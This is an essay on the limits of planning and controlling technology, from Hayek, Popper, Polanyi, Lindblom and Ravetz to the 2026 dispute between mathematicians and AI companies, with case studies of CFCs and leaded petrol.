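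This is a good answer to Lange, but computers now record some local knowledge as well as speeding up arithmetic. Companies keep live records of stock, machines and space on ships, which were Hayek's examples of knowledge that a central authority could not get. Large retailers use such records to coordinate thousands of suppliers, although they also rely on prices from outside markets. Hayek said that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", but some of it now can. How much of it planners still cannot get is an empirical question, and the answer differs between industries.

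### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* was about forecasts of whole societies. He gave the name "historicism" to theories that claim to find the laws by which history develops, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, quotes the five steps of the argument from Popper's preface. They are roughly these:

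1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the main aim of historicism is misguided.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, human or mechanical, can scientifically predict its own future results. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

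Marx faced a further difficulty because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and do something about them, which may have made his forecast self-defeating.

The argument is weakest in the move to the third step, because new knowledge affects some parts of the future much more than others. The persistence of CFCs, for example, was predictable whatever anyone discovered later. People can also sometimes predict the pace of discovery without knowing its content. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. It roughly did, though Moore could not have described all the manufacturing methods this would require.

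McDonough notes that Popper immediately said his argument did not rule out every social prediction. Popper accepted that economists could forecast that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. If the argument is sound, it rules out a scientific timetable for a society that keeps inventing things. An assessor can still predict that a chemical will poison fish if it reaches a river, but not what the chemical industry will look like in fifty years.

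Popper's alternative was piecemeal social engineering, which means changing one institution at a time, comparing the results with what was expected and watching for unwanted consequences. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result. Popper added that reformers who want to remake society soon find they have to remake people to fit it. They then lose any test of failure, because they can treat anyone who dislikes the new society as not yet ready for it.

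Popper wrote that piecemeal and utopian social engineers differ less in the scale of their plans than in their caution and readiness for surprises. His argument is therefore compatible with a large programme whose managers check their results and are willing to change course, but it counts against a programme so large that nobody can trace its effects.

### Whether anyone can plan science

The physicist J. D. Bernal argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that Britain underfunded its scientists, organised them badly and applied too much of their work to profit and war. He wanted the country to spend far more on research and direct it towards human needs, and he admired the Soviet Union for trying to do so. Bernal knew that nobody can schedule a discovery, but he thought that a flexible plan could still decide where people should look, and that leaving the choice to individual scientists,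 funders and firms was a worse way of deciding.

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi attacks the movement Bernal belonged to, though he does not name Bernal. He recalls a crowded meeting of the Association of Scientific Workers in London in January 1943, which resolved that scientists would no longer do research for its own sake. Polanyi calls the aim of steering science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

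Polanyi's main argument was an analogy between science and a group of people trying to complete a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. If one person directs the others, they can work no faster than that person can think. They do best working in sight of one another, so that each piece placed shows the others what to try next. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results and choosing their own problems. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and he thought these overlapping judgements kept standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine.

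Polanyi also argued that the uses of research are too unpredictable to guide it. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not have foreseen this when he began his work. But by January 1945 thousands of people were secretly building the bomb. Polanyi and Russell's failure to think of a use was therefore a case of institutional ignorance, because some people elsewhere already knew of one.

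In 1945 Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could develop science in a more balanced way. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. Darwin called the committees' reports "rather disappointing", and the universities seem to have ignored the recommendations. Polanyi concluded that a central authority cannot do much better than give money and posts to the most distinguished scientists in growing fields. The episode is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the committees had no money to distribute and no power over appointments.

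*Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but recommends a more moderate version of his conclusions. That seems right, because Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is a good argument against telling scientists how to solve their problems but a weaker one against deciding how many people should work on malaria, since funders have to divide their money somehow.

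### Large programmes that worked

People who argue that governments can direct research usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. In both cases a central authority set the goal, and very large organisations reached it.

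Polanyi anticipated this objection. He accepted that scientists might willingly work on public tasks in an emergency, and he excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. Márta Fehér explains that he distinguished pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which has practical aims. This exclusion protects his theory but limits its relevance to technology assessment, because much of the technology that governments want to assess comes from such laboratories.

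Neither programme followed a complete plan from start to finish. The managers of the Manhattan Project did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. In 1944 their scientists found that a gun-type design would not work with reactor-made plutonium, and they reorganised Los Alamos around a different design. This approach is close to what Popper and Collingridge recommended, except that it cost a great deal and had a fixed goal.

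The programmes also had advantages that planners often lack. The basic physics was known when the main spending began, money was plentiful, and anyone would be able to tell whether the project had succeeded. In January 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of effort against cancer, naming the atom and the Moon as precedents. Researchers learned a great deal, but they did not yet understand the disease well enough to engineer a cure, and the American death rate from cancer kept rising for about another twenty years.

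The Manhattan Project shows that a government can sometimes plan the development of a technology, but it gives no reason to think that the same government could have planned the consequences. The engineers at Los Alamos had to make a device explode. Foreseeing the bomb's social effects was a different task, which required predicting how governments would behave for decades. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race, and an arms race followed. But in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years unless the arms race stopped. The arms race continued, and no country used a nuclear weapon in war.

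### Muddling through

Lindblom, an American political scientist, was more interested in ordinary officials. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) he compared a "root" method, which starts from fundamentals every time, with a "branch" method, which starts from the present situation and changes it a little. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* sets out his contrasts side by side, and in simpler words they are these:

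| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Officials clarify them before comparing policies | Officials work out goals and policies together |
| Means and ends | Officials choose the ends, then look for means | The two are hard to separate |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they want different things |
| Analysis | It covers every important factor | It leaves out important outcomes, options and values |
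| Theory | Officials often rely on it heavily | Officials rely mostly on a series of comparisons |

An official using the root method on inflation would first rank price stability against employment, profits, savings and everything else that matters. The official would then list every possible policy and work out its effect on each goal. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem, and that in practice officials compare a few familiar policies that differ slightly from the current one.

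In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) used the example of the American federal budget, which came to about $70 billion and filled a 2,000-page document, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. Dividing the work among committees helps, but then someone has to coordinate them, and each develops its own goals. Elections do not settle the goals either, because people may vote for a candidate whose foreign policy they dislike. Two legislators may support the same tax cut because one wants lower taxes and the other wants full employment. Requiring them to agree on their reasons first might only prevent them from agreeing on the cut.

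The branch method leaves out important consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's defense that every important interest has a "watchdog". If one agency overlooks farmers, the farmers or another agency will complain, and the policy will change. This works only if the people affected know they have grounds to complain and are able to do so. No one was watching for damage to the ozone layer before 1974, and people who are not yet born cannot lobby.

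In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up well. Lindblom's case for small steps is more open to dispute. In *Muddling Through — "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected that small steps are adequate only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the available means of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise, he thought, Lindblom had given officials who disliked change a respectable excuse. A powerful new technology is unlikely to meet Dror's conditions, since there may be no existing policy to adjust.

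Lindblom replied in 1979, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, that frequent small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large reform. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the small changes happen. *Lindblom's lament* points out that incrementalism implies some change, whereas governments often make none, and argues that the attraction of the status quo explains much of the inaction that Lindblom himself regretted.

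The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He imagined a weather satellite with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other examining the places where the first shows something unusual. In the same way, officials would occasionally review the whole field roughly, make a few fundamental decisions and then proceed by small steps. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it answers part of Dror's objection, but it works only if the rough survey detects the problem.

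### Problems without a final definition

Economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, had already given one answer in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They distinguished "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle or an equation, from "wicked" ones. A tame problem may be very hard, but people can state it fully and recognise a solution. They gave ten characteristics of wicked problems, of which these matter most for planning:

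- There is no final formulation of the problem, because the way people describe it depends on the solution they have in mind.
- Nothing in the problem shows the planner when to stop. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are better or worse, and people with different interests judge them differently.
- Every attempt has lasting consequences, so there are no free trials.

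Poverty was one of their examples. If poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills, and a lack of skills may come from poor schools or poor health. A planner who settles on schools as the cause has defined poverty as an education problem and already chosen most of the remedy. Planners therefore cannot finish defining the problem first and then hand it to analysts to solve.

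On this view, Apollo was an enormous but tame problem. Whether the Moon landing was the best use of the money was a wicked problem, which no engineer could have solved. Much technology assessment also deals with wicked problems. Toxicologists can measure what a pesticide does to bees, but they cannot settle by measurement whether the problem is the pesticide, the price of food or the way people farm.

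Rittel and Webber's claim that planners cannot solve wicked problems by trial and error is too strong. Their example was a motorway, which a city cannot build to see how it works and then easily remove. But Stockholm tested a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, and traffic entering and leaving the centre fell by about a fifth. Residents then voted to keep the charge. The trial cost money and affected people, but the city could have switched the system off. Whether planners can experiment depends on what they are building as well as on how wicked the problem is.

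Rittel and Webber did not recommend small steps as a general remedy, because they thought solving a problem at too low a level could make the larger one harder to solve. For example, an office that computerises its paperwork may save money, but the new system also makes its existing organisation more expensive to change. Together, such improvements produce the entrenchment that Collingridge wanted to avoid. Rittel and Webber preferred to treat planning as an argument in which the people affected propose and revise competing descriptions of the problem. They did not say how to end the argument when a decision is urgent.

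## Ravetz's critique of industrialised science

Michael Polanyi trusted scientists to maintain standards by judging their neighbours' work. Jerome Ravetz, who taught the history and philosophy of science at Leeds, thought this system suited a small academic community and was breaking down as research grew. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Ravetz (1971) blamed the shift from academic to industrialised science, which depends on contracts and sponsors' money.

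### Research as a craft

In a later interview, *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, Ravetz (2016) summed up the book's view of research as craft work on "intellectually constructed classes of things and events". He meant that scientists partly define the things they study. To find out whether a pesticide is harmful, a toxicologist has to choose an animal, a dose, a period and a sign of illness to count. A colleague might choose differently and get a different answer without either of them having made a mistake.

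Textbooks only partly describe the skills research takes. An experienced researcher knows which instrument drifts in warm weather and which results look too tidy. A finished result is still a proposed solution to a problem. Other scientists may then test it, adapt it and use it in their own work, but many results never get that far.

All this makes quality hard to control. A journal's referee reads a paper but rarely repeats the experiment, and cannot see the failed runs that the author left out. Ravetz therefore thought that objective knowledge depends on scientists' commitment to doing good work. In a small field, where people knew each other, a careless worker could soon lose colleagues' trust. *What is science’s crisis really about?* (Saltelli and Funtowicz, 2017) describes Ravetz's fear that growth would replace this community with a larger society that rates its members by metrics,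 such as counts of papers. People can game any such metric. Ravetz argued that rewards and penalties would not maintain quality unless scientists were also willing to enforce unwritten standards.

### How research degrades

A laboratory can produce poor work even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose it has thirty staff and a machine that costs £2 million a year to run. Its director has to promise a sponsor results before anyone has obtained them, and win the next contract before finishing the present one. The junior staff are on short contracts and depend on the director to renew them. When an awkward result turns up, investigating it would take a year that the sponsor's contract doesn't cover, and the person who noticed it has little reason to insist.

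Ravetz distinguished four kinds of degraded research:

- Shoddy science is careless or pointless work that journals publish anyway. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth suffers once public debt passes 90% of national income. Other economists later found a spreadsheet error and further faults, but Saltelli and Funtowicz note that governments had already acted on the advice and did not reconsider.
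- Entrepreneurial science serves mainly to win money and influence for the people who run it. In the 1980s physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory promoted an X-ray laser to the Reagan administration as a defence against missiles, in terms that the head of the laboratory's own weapons programme thought misleading. The laser never became a weapon.
- Reckless science goes ahead although nobody knows what it may do to the world outside. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific to study the effects. The explosion created a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.
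- Dirty science has a harmful purpose from the start. In the 1950s British government chemists developed the nerve agent VX from a family of insecticides.

There is good evidence that much published research is unreliable. When the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies, they could confirm only about a third of the results, though other researchers dispute their methods. But most psychology laboratories are small and cheap, so large projects cannot explain those failures. Pressure to publish explains them better. Particle physicists need bigger machines and teams than almost any other scientists, yet they found the Higgs boson in 2012 with two competing teams using separate detectors. Size and cost seem to matter less for reliability than whether rivals can check the work.

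### Why assessors should worry

As Collingridge also saw, the people who know a technology best often work for the organisations that promote it. They can mislead an assessor without lying if they have been asked to study only whether the technology works, and not what else it does.

In the 1960s the American sugar industry sponsored research that cast doubt on the dangers of sugar and blamed fat for heart disease. Ravetz recalls that the nutritional establishment destroyed the career of John Yudkin, who had blamed sugar for obesity. Saltelli and Funtowicz treat the sponsored research as clearly corrupted, but in 2018 the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed this. They argued that industry funding was normal at the time and that many scientists already had their own reasons for suspecting fat. If they are right, a government in 1970 could have removed every conflict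 of interest from its advisory panel and still received much the same advice.

Some harms fall outside the scope of every project. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, who developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, had no reason to study the upper atmosphere. More independent research would have improved the chances of someone looking there, but independent researchers can also miss a hazard. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973, a year before the warning about ozone, that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

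Ravetz hoped that some researchers would develop a "critical science" that investigates the harm industrial technology does and publicises the findings. He had in mind scientists like the biologist Barry Commoner. From 1958 Commoner and other scientists and residents of St Louis collected several hundred thousand milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that builds up in bone. The levels rose with the testing, and the survey became part of the public case for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The survey helped people correct a mistake, but it could not have warned them before the testing began, because it measured strontium that children had already absorbed.

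Critical science also needs funding. In the 1960s and 1970s, much of its energy came from activist groups such as the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science and the American Union of Concerned Scientists, both of which appear in Intersecting Processes' *The critique of science during the 1970s*. Brian Martin, who read Ravetz's book at the time as a physics student in Sydney and later moved into science studies, argues that academics then took over the radicals' insights and made them harmless. The academics wrote for one another about how scientists persuade each other of facts, and few activists had heard of their work.

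### Post-normal science

Ravetz and the philosopher Silvio Funtowicz turned the critique into advice for policymakers in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993). They called science "post-normal" when facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and decisions urgent. The name refers to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept.

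Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a graph with system uncertainty on the horizontal axis and decision stakes on the vertical. System uncertainty covers how poorly people understand what they are trying to manage, and decision stakes are what the various parties stand to gain or lose. Arcs around the corner where both are low divide the graph into three zones, so a problem can reach the outer zone through high uncertainty, high stakes or both.

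| Zone | Uncertainty and stakes | Who judges the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Both low | Specialists | Testing water for a known pollutant against an agreed limit |
| Professional consultancy | Moderate | Professionals, using their own judgement | A surgeon who meets a surprise during an operation |
| Post-normal science | Either or both high | Specialists and an extended peer community | Deciding whether to kill badgers to protect cattle from tuberculosis |

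An extended peer community includes people outside the relevant disciplines who have a stake in the question or useful knowledge of it, such as residents, patients, journalists and whistle-blowers. They bring what Ravetz calls "extended facts", which may include leaked documents or residents' own counts of illnesses in their neighbourhood. Specialists remain members, but they no longer decide alone whether the evidence is good enough.

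The diagram's axes have no units, so people can argue about where a problem belongs. High stakes alone can also make a problem post-normal on the diagram, which seems too broad. The stakes in designing an airliner's wing are very high, but engineers understand wings well and passengers would add little to the calculation. Funtowicz and Ravetz's argument is stronger when high stakes give somebody a reason to contest facts that would otherwise seem settled.

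The case of badgers and cattle tuberculosis shows that a large, well-designed experiment can reduce uncertainty without settling what to do. Ravetz uses the example for a different reason. He says the scientific approach would be to remove badgers from an area and see whether its cattle recover, but that public opposition makes this unfeasible. British scientists had in fact done it, killing about 11,000 badgers in a randomised trial between 1998 and 2005. Tuberculosis in cattle fell by about a quarter inside the culled areas and rose by a similar proportion just outside them, probably because the surviving badgers roamed further. The scientists in charge concluded that culling could make no meaningful contribution to controlling the disease, but the government's chief scientific adviser looked at the same results and disagreed.

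### How the ideas reached assessors

Funtowicz worked for many years at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, which Ravetz names as a place that promotes the new view of science. Ravetz and Funtowicz also helped write guidance on uncertainty that the Dutch environmental assessment agency issued in 2003. The guidance covers how analysts frame a problem and whom they should involve, as well as the likely error in their figures. Post-normal science therefore entered the working instructions of an agency that advised the Dutch government on environmental policy.

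The evidence is thinner elsewhere. The University of Oxford calls Ravetz's approach to scientists' social responsibility "highly influential", but this praise does not show that anyone carried out an assessment differently. Saltelli and Funtowicz cite writers who proposed post-normal science for government advice and risk regulation, which shows interest but not adoption. They also complain that reports on scientific advice by the OECD in 2015 and UNESCO in 2016 ignored the crisis in science.

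Any influence Ravetz had on responsible innovation is inferred from similar ideas. Its supporters also want researchers to question their own assumptions and consult outsiders, but they could have taken those ideas from participatory technology assessment or the environmental movement. Ravetz's allies Saltelli and Funtowicz cite a 2009 pamphlet on citizen scientists by Jack Stilgoe, who later helped write a leading framework for responsible innovation, but their citation isn't evidence that Stilgoe drew on Ravetz.

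### Objections and replies

Ravetz's history can sound like nostalgia for a time when scientists were poor, honest and few. Galileo named Jupiter's moons after the Medici family to win their patronage. Isaac Newton secretly wrote much of the Royal Society report that found in his favour against Leibniz. Small communities also kept people out, and the Royal Society elected no women as Fellows until 1945. Ravetz can reply that his argument requires only that personal trust works less well as the number of scientists grows and sponsors gain power, not that it once worked perfectly.

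That reply is fair but hard to test. Saltelli and Funtowicz cite survey evidence that about a third of scientists admit to questionable research practices and 2% to falsifying results. Nobody ran such surveys in 1930, so these figures cannot show a decline. Scholars also disagree about the present. *Cargo-cult statistics and scientific crisis* (Stark and Saltelli, 2018) contrasts the historian Steven Shapin, who thinks scientists' ethical commitment still keeps science going, with Ravetz, who finds this view charitable.

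Another difficulty is deciding who belongs in an extended peer community. Saltelli and Funtowicz would include "all relevant perspectives", but someone has to decide which are relevant. Ravetz points to Flint in Michigan, where residents complained about their water after the city changed its supply in 2014, and officials reassured them. In 2015 residents collected samples for scientists at Virginia Tech, who found high levels of lead. The residents were right, but after 1998 many parents were just as sure that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism, and large studies found no link. People who experience a problem do not reliably know its cause.

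Defenders of the idea can answer that outsiders should help choose the questions and check the work, without deciding what the facts are. In Flint, residents insisted on a test and chemists measured the lead. Medical researchers can likewise let patients help frame a study while keeping the same standards for its results. Exactly who is admitted then matters less, because including someone who is mistaken leads to a wasted test rather than a wrong conclusion. This division of roles does not help when money or time allows only one test and several groups want different ones.

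Ravetz says there are no simple, absolute answers, and a tobacco company can use that to claim that its doubts deserve as much respect as anyone's findings. Ravetz did not intend this relativism. He says most uses of science in human affairs are fairly straightforward, and his complaint about Yudkin's treatment makes sense only if some theories are better than others. But he was not always careful to separate straightforward science from post-normal science. In 2016 he classed climate science as post-normal and remarked that people with reservations about the danger might be wrong but "do not lack influence", though their influence is not evidence about the climate. Scientists then had strong evidence that people were warming the planet, but were much less sure how fast the ice sheets would melt. The post-normal label is therefore safer when applied to particular questions than to a whole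 science.

### Companies and the mathematicians' statement

Ravetz wrote mainly about laboratories that worked for outside sponsors. In AI, the same company often sponsors the research, carries it out and sells the product. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Academics can examine models that companies publish, but few universities can afford to train comparable ones, and outsiders cannot see companies' private data.

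These figures show who builds the models but don't measure the quality of the research. Secrecy affects quality more directly because it prevents rivals from checking the work. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but Scientific American reports that more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods. In June 2026, mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration warns of a commercial incentive to overstate what AI products can do and asks governments to invest in public computing as an alternative to companies' systems, The Next Web reports.

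The dispute became much sharper on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, also published it on his blog.

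The medallists object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks for their models. They describe problem-solving as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians ordinarily spend a long time discussing a solution, simplifying it and connecting it to other work, until a student can learn it from a textbook. Students also build their skills by attempting problems. The medallists fear that if companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematics will gain true statements but lose the people and ideas that make them useful. They add that companies often announce results too quickly to explain the methods or credit earlier work.

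The declaration doesn't mention Ravetz, but its complaint resembles his account of entrepreneurial science, in which research serves the needs of the organisation that runs it. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports Tao's fear that companies are using AI mainly to test their models rather than to help science. Ravetz's charge of shoddy work fits less well, because mathematicians can check a proof whoever produced it, and computers can check one written in a formal language. However, OpenAI's 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Without that explanation, readers can be unsure what they have learned from a proof, even if it is correct.

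Credit still depends on the informal norms that Ravetz thought industry would weaken. His book has a chapter on how scientists protect their property, which in research is largely their claim to a result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had released AI-assisted work on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing of his research and copying the pair's unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. A proof checker cannot settle that dispute because it tests whether an argument is valid, not where the idea came from.

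Understanding also matters to people who only want answers. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Technology assessors may likewise receive a correct answer about a chemical's toxicity and never think to ask how long the chemical stays in the air.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, accepts that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the declaration's ranking of understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. This weakens the claim that companies have departed from a goal all mathematicians share, but it does little to answer the complaints about haste and credit.

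Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other criticisms. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently. Ravetz would probably have agreed, since he thought academic research had become industrialised long before AI companies took an interest in it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that standards of understanding have changed before. Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to reject it. The analogy is weakest on speed, because mathematicians took decades to absorb the enormous proof that classified the finite simple groups,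 whereas OpenAI released over 350 findings around the time of the Navier–Stokes result.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, which shows how widespread the worry is but not whether the predicted damage will occur. Some had changed their minds quickly. Tao, for example, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

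Mathematicians have also had to decide how much contact with companies is compatible with independence. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him. When 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president that month about the dangers of AI, they wanted to show that the alarm was more than company hype. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presents mathematicians as able to judge the speed of AI development independently. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people with industry ties protected the letter from an obvious criticism, but a government that applied the same rule to its AI advisers would lose Tao's advice.

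## Historical cases of risks managed in time and too late

Collingridge and Ravetz gave reasons to expect that people will notice a technology's harms late and act on them later still. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared that expectation with about forty years of regulation. He concluded that the dilemma of control is real but much worse for some risks than for others.

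Collingridge assumed that as a technology ages, knowledge improves but control gets harder. Parson looks at the two separately. Knowledge conditions are good when people understand what causes a harm and what would reduce it, and control conditions are good when someone has the technical means, legal power and political support to act. Parson sorts past risks into six overlapping groups and finds that societies have managed those in the first three rows better than the rest.

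| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Adequate, usually after a political fight | Smoke and waste from a new factory |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Weak | Strong | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Hazard that arises in research | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Weak at first | Weak, because people already use the product widely | CFCs, acid rain |
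| Effects that depend on how people respond | Weak | Weak, because the users are scattered | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children |
| Loosely defined technology | Very weak | Weak, because rules easily miss their target | Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology |

AI is in the last row because the term covers many activities with different risks. A rule written for all of them can restrict harmless activities and still fail to restrict dangerous ones.

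### CFCs and the ozone layer

By June 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning, companies were making roughly 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases would drift upwards unchanged until ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

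ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, which is why a trace gas could do so much damage.

Parson expects delay when scientists discover a new way that a product can cause harm, because honest doubts about the discovery get mixed up with the objections of the product's sellers. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but sales for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics grew, and by the mid-1980s world output was back near its 1974 level. The US National Academy of Sciences raised its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this,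 because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It first required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by 1998. But it provided for regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits, so they could correct the treaty even though they could not undo the pollution. By 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. In 2022 the UN's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA had estimated in 2009 that, without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

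The phase-out of CFCs refutes the claim that timely control is impossible. Governments and companies got rid of an entrenched product, late but before the worst of the harm. It helped that few firms made CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the damage depended more on chemistry than on how people behaved.

They were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers had chosen bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone was ready to deal with it.

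### Leaded petrol

Controlling leaded petrol took half a century, even though people knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone added it to fuel. Thomas Midgley, who later helped develop CFCs, discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The following spring Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, described the dilemma of control 55 years before Collingridge did. He warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that nearly every driver would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

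A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from leaded petrol. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. But the fuel had been on sale for only three years, and the committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease. It asked for more research at public expense.

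Industry paid for most of the research instead. Robert Kehoe, the authority on lead whom Collingridge criticised, was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont financed. Kehoe dominated the evidence for about forty years, and his argument was roughly this:

1. Lead occurs naturally in food and water, so everybody's body contains some.
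2. The body excretes lead about as fast as it absorbs it.
3. Lead poisons people only above a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood.
4. The public was well below that threshold, so anyone who wanted restrictions had to prove actual harm.

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had earlier worked out the age of the Earth, challenged the first step in Kehoe's argument. Kehoe had shown that lead in the body was typical, but not that it was natural. Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before they began to mine and smelt it. He soon lost research contracts, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

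The first effective reason for removing lead from petrol was that it ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting widely in 1975 to reduce other pollutants. Garages therefore had to sell unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. This evidence helped the Environmental Protection Agency justify a further cut of about 90% in the lead allowed in petrol in the mid-1980s. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to do so, in 2021. American health officials now follow up any child with more than 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

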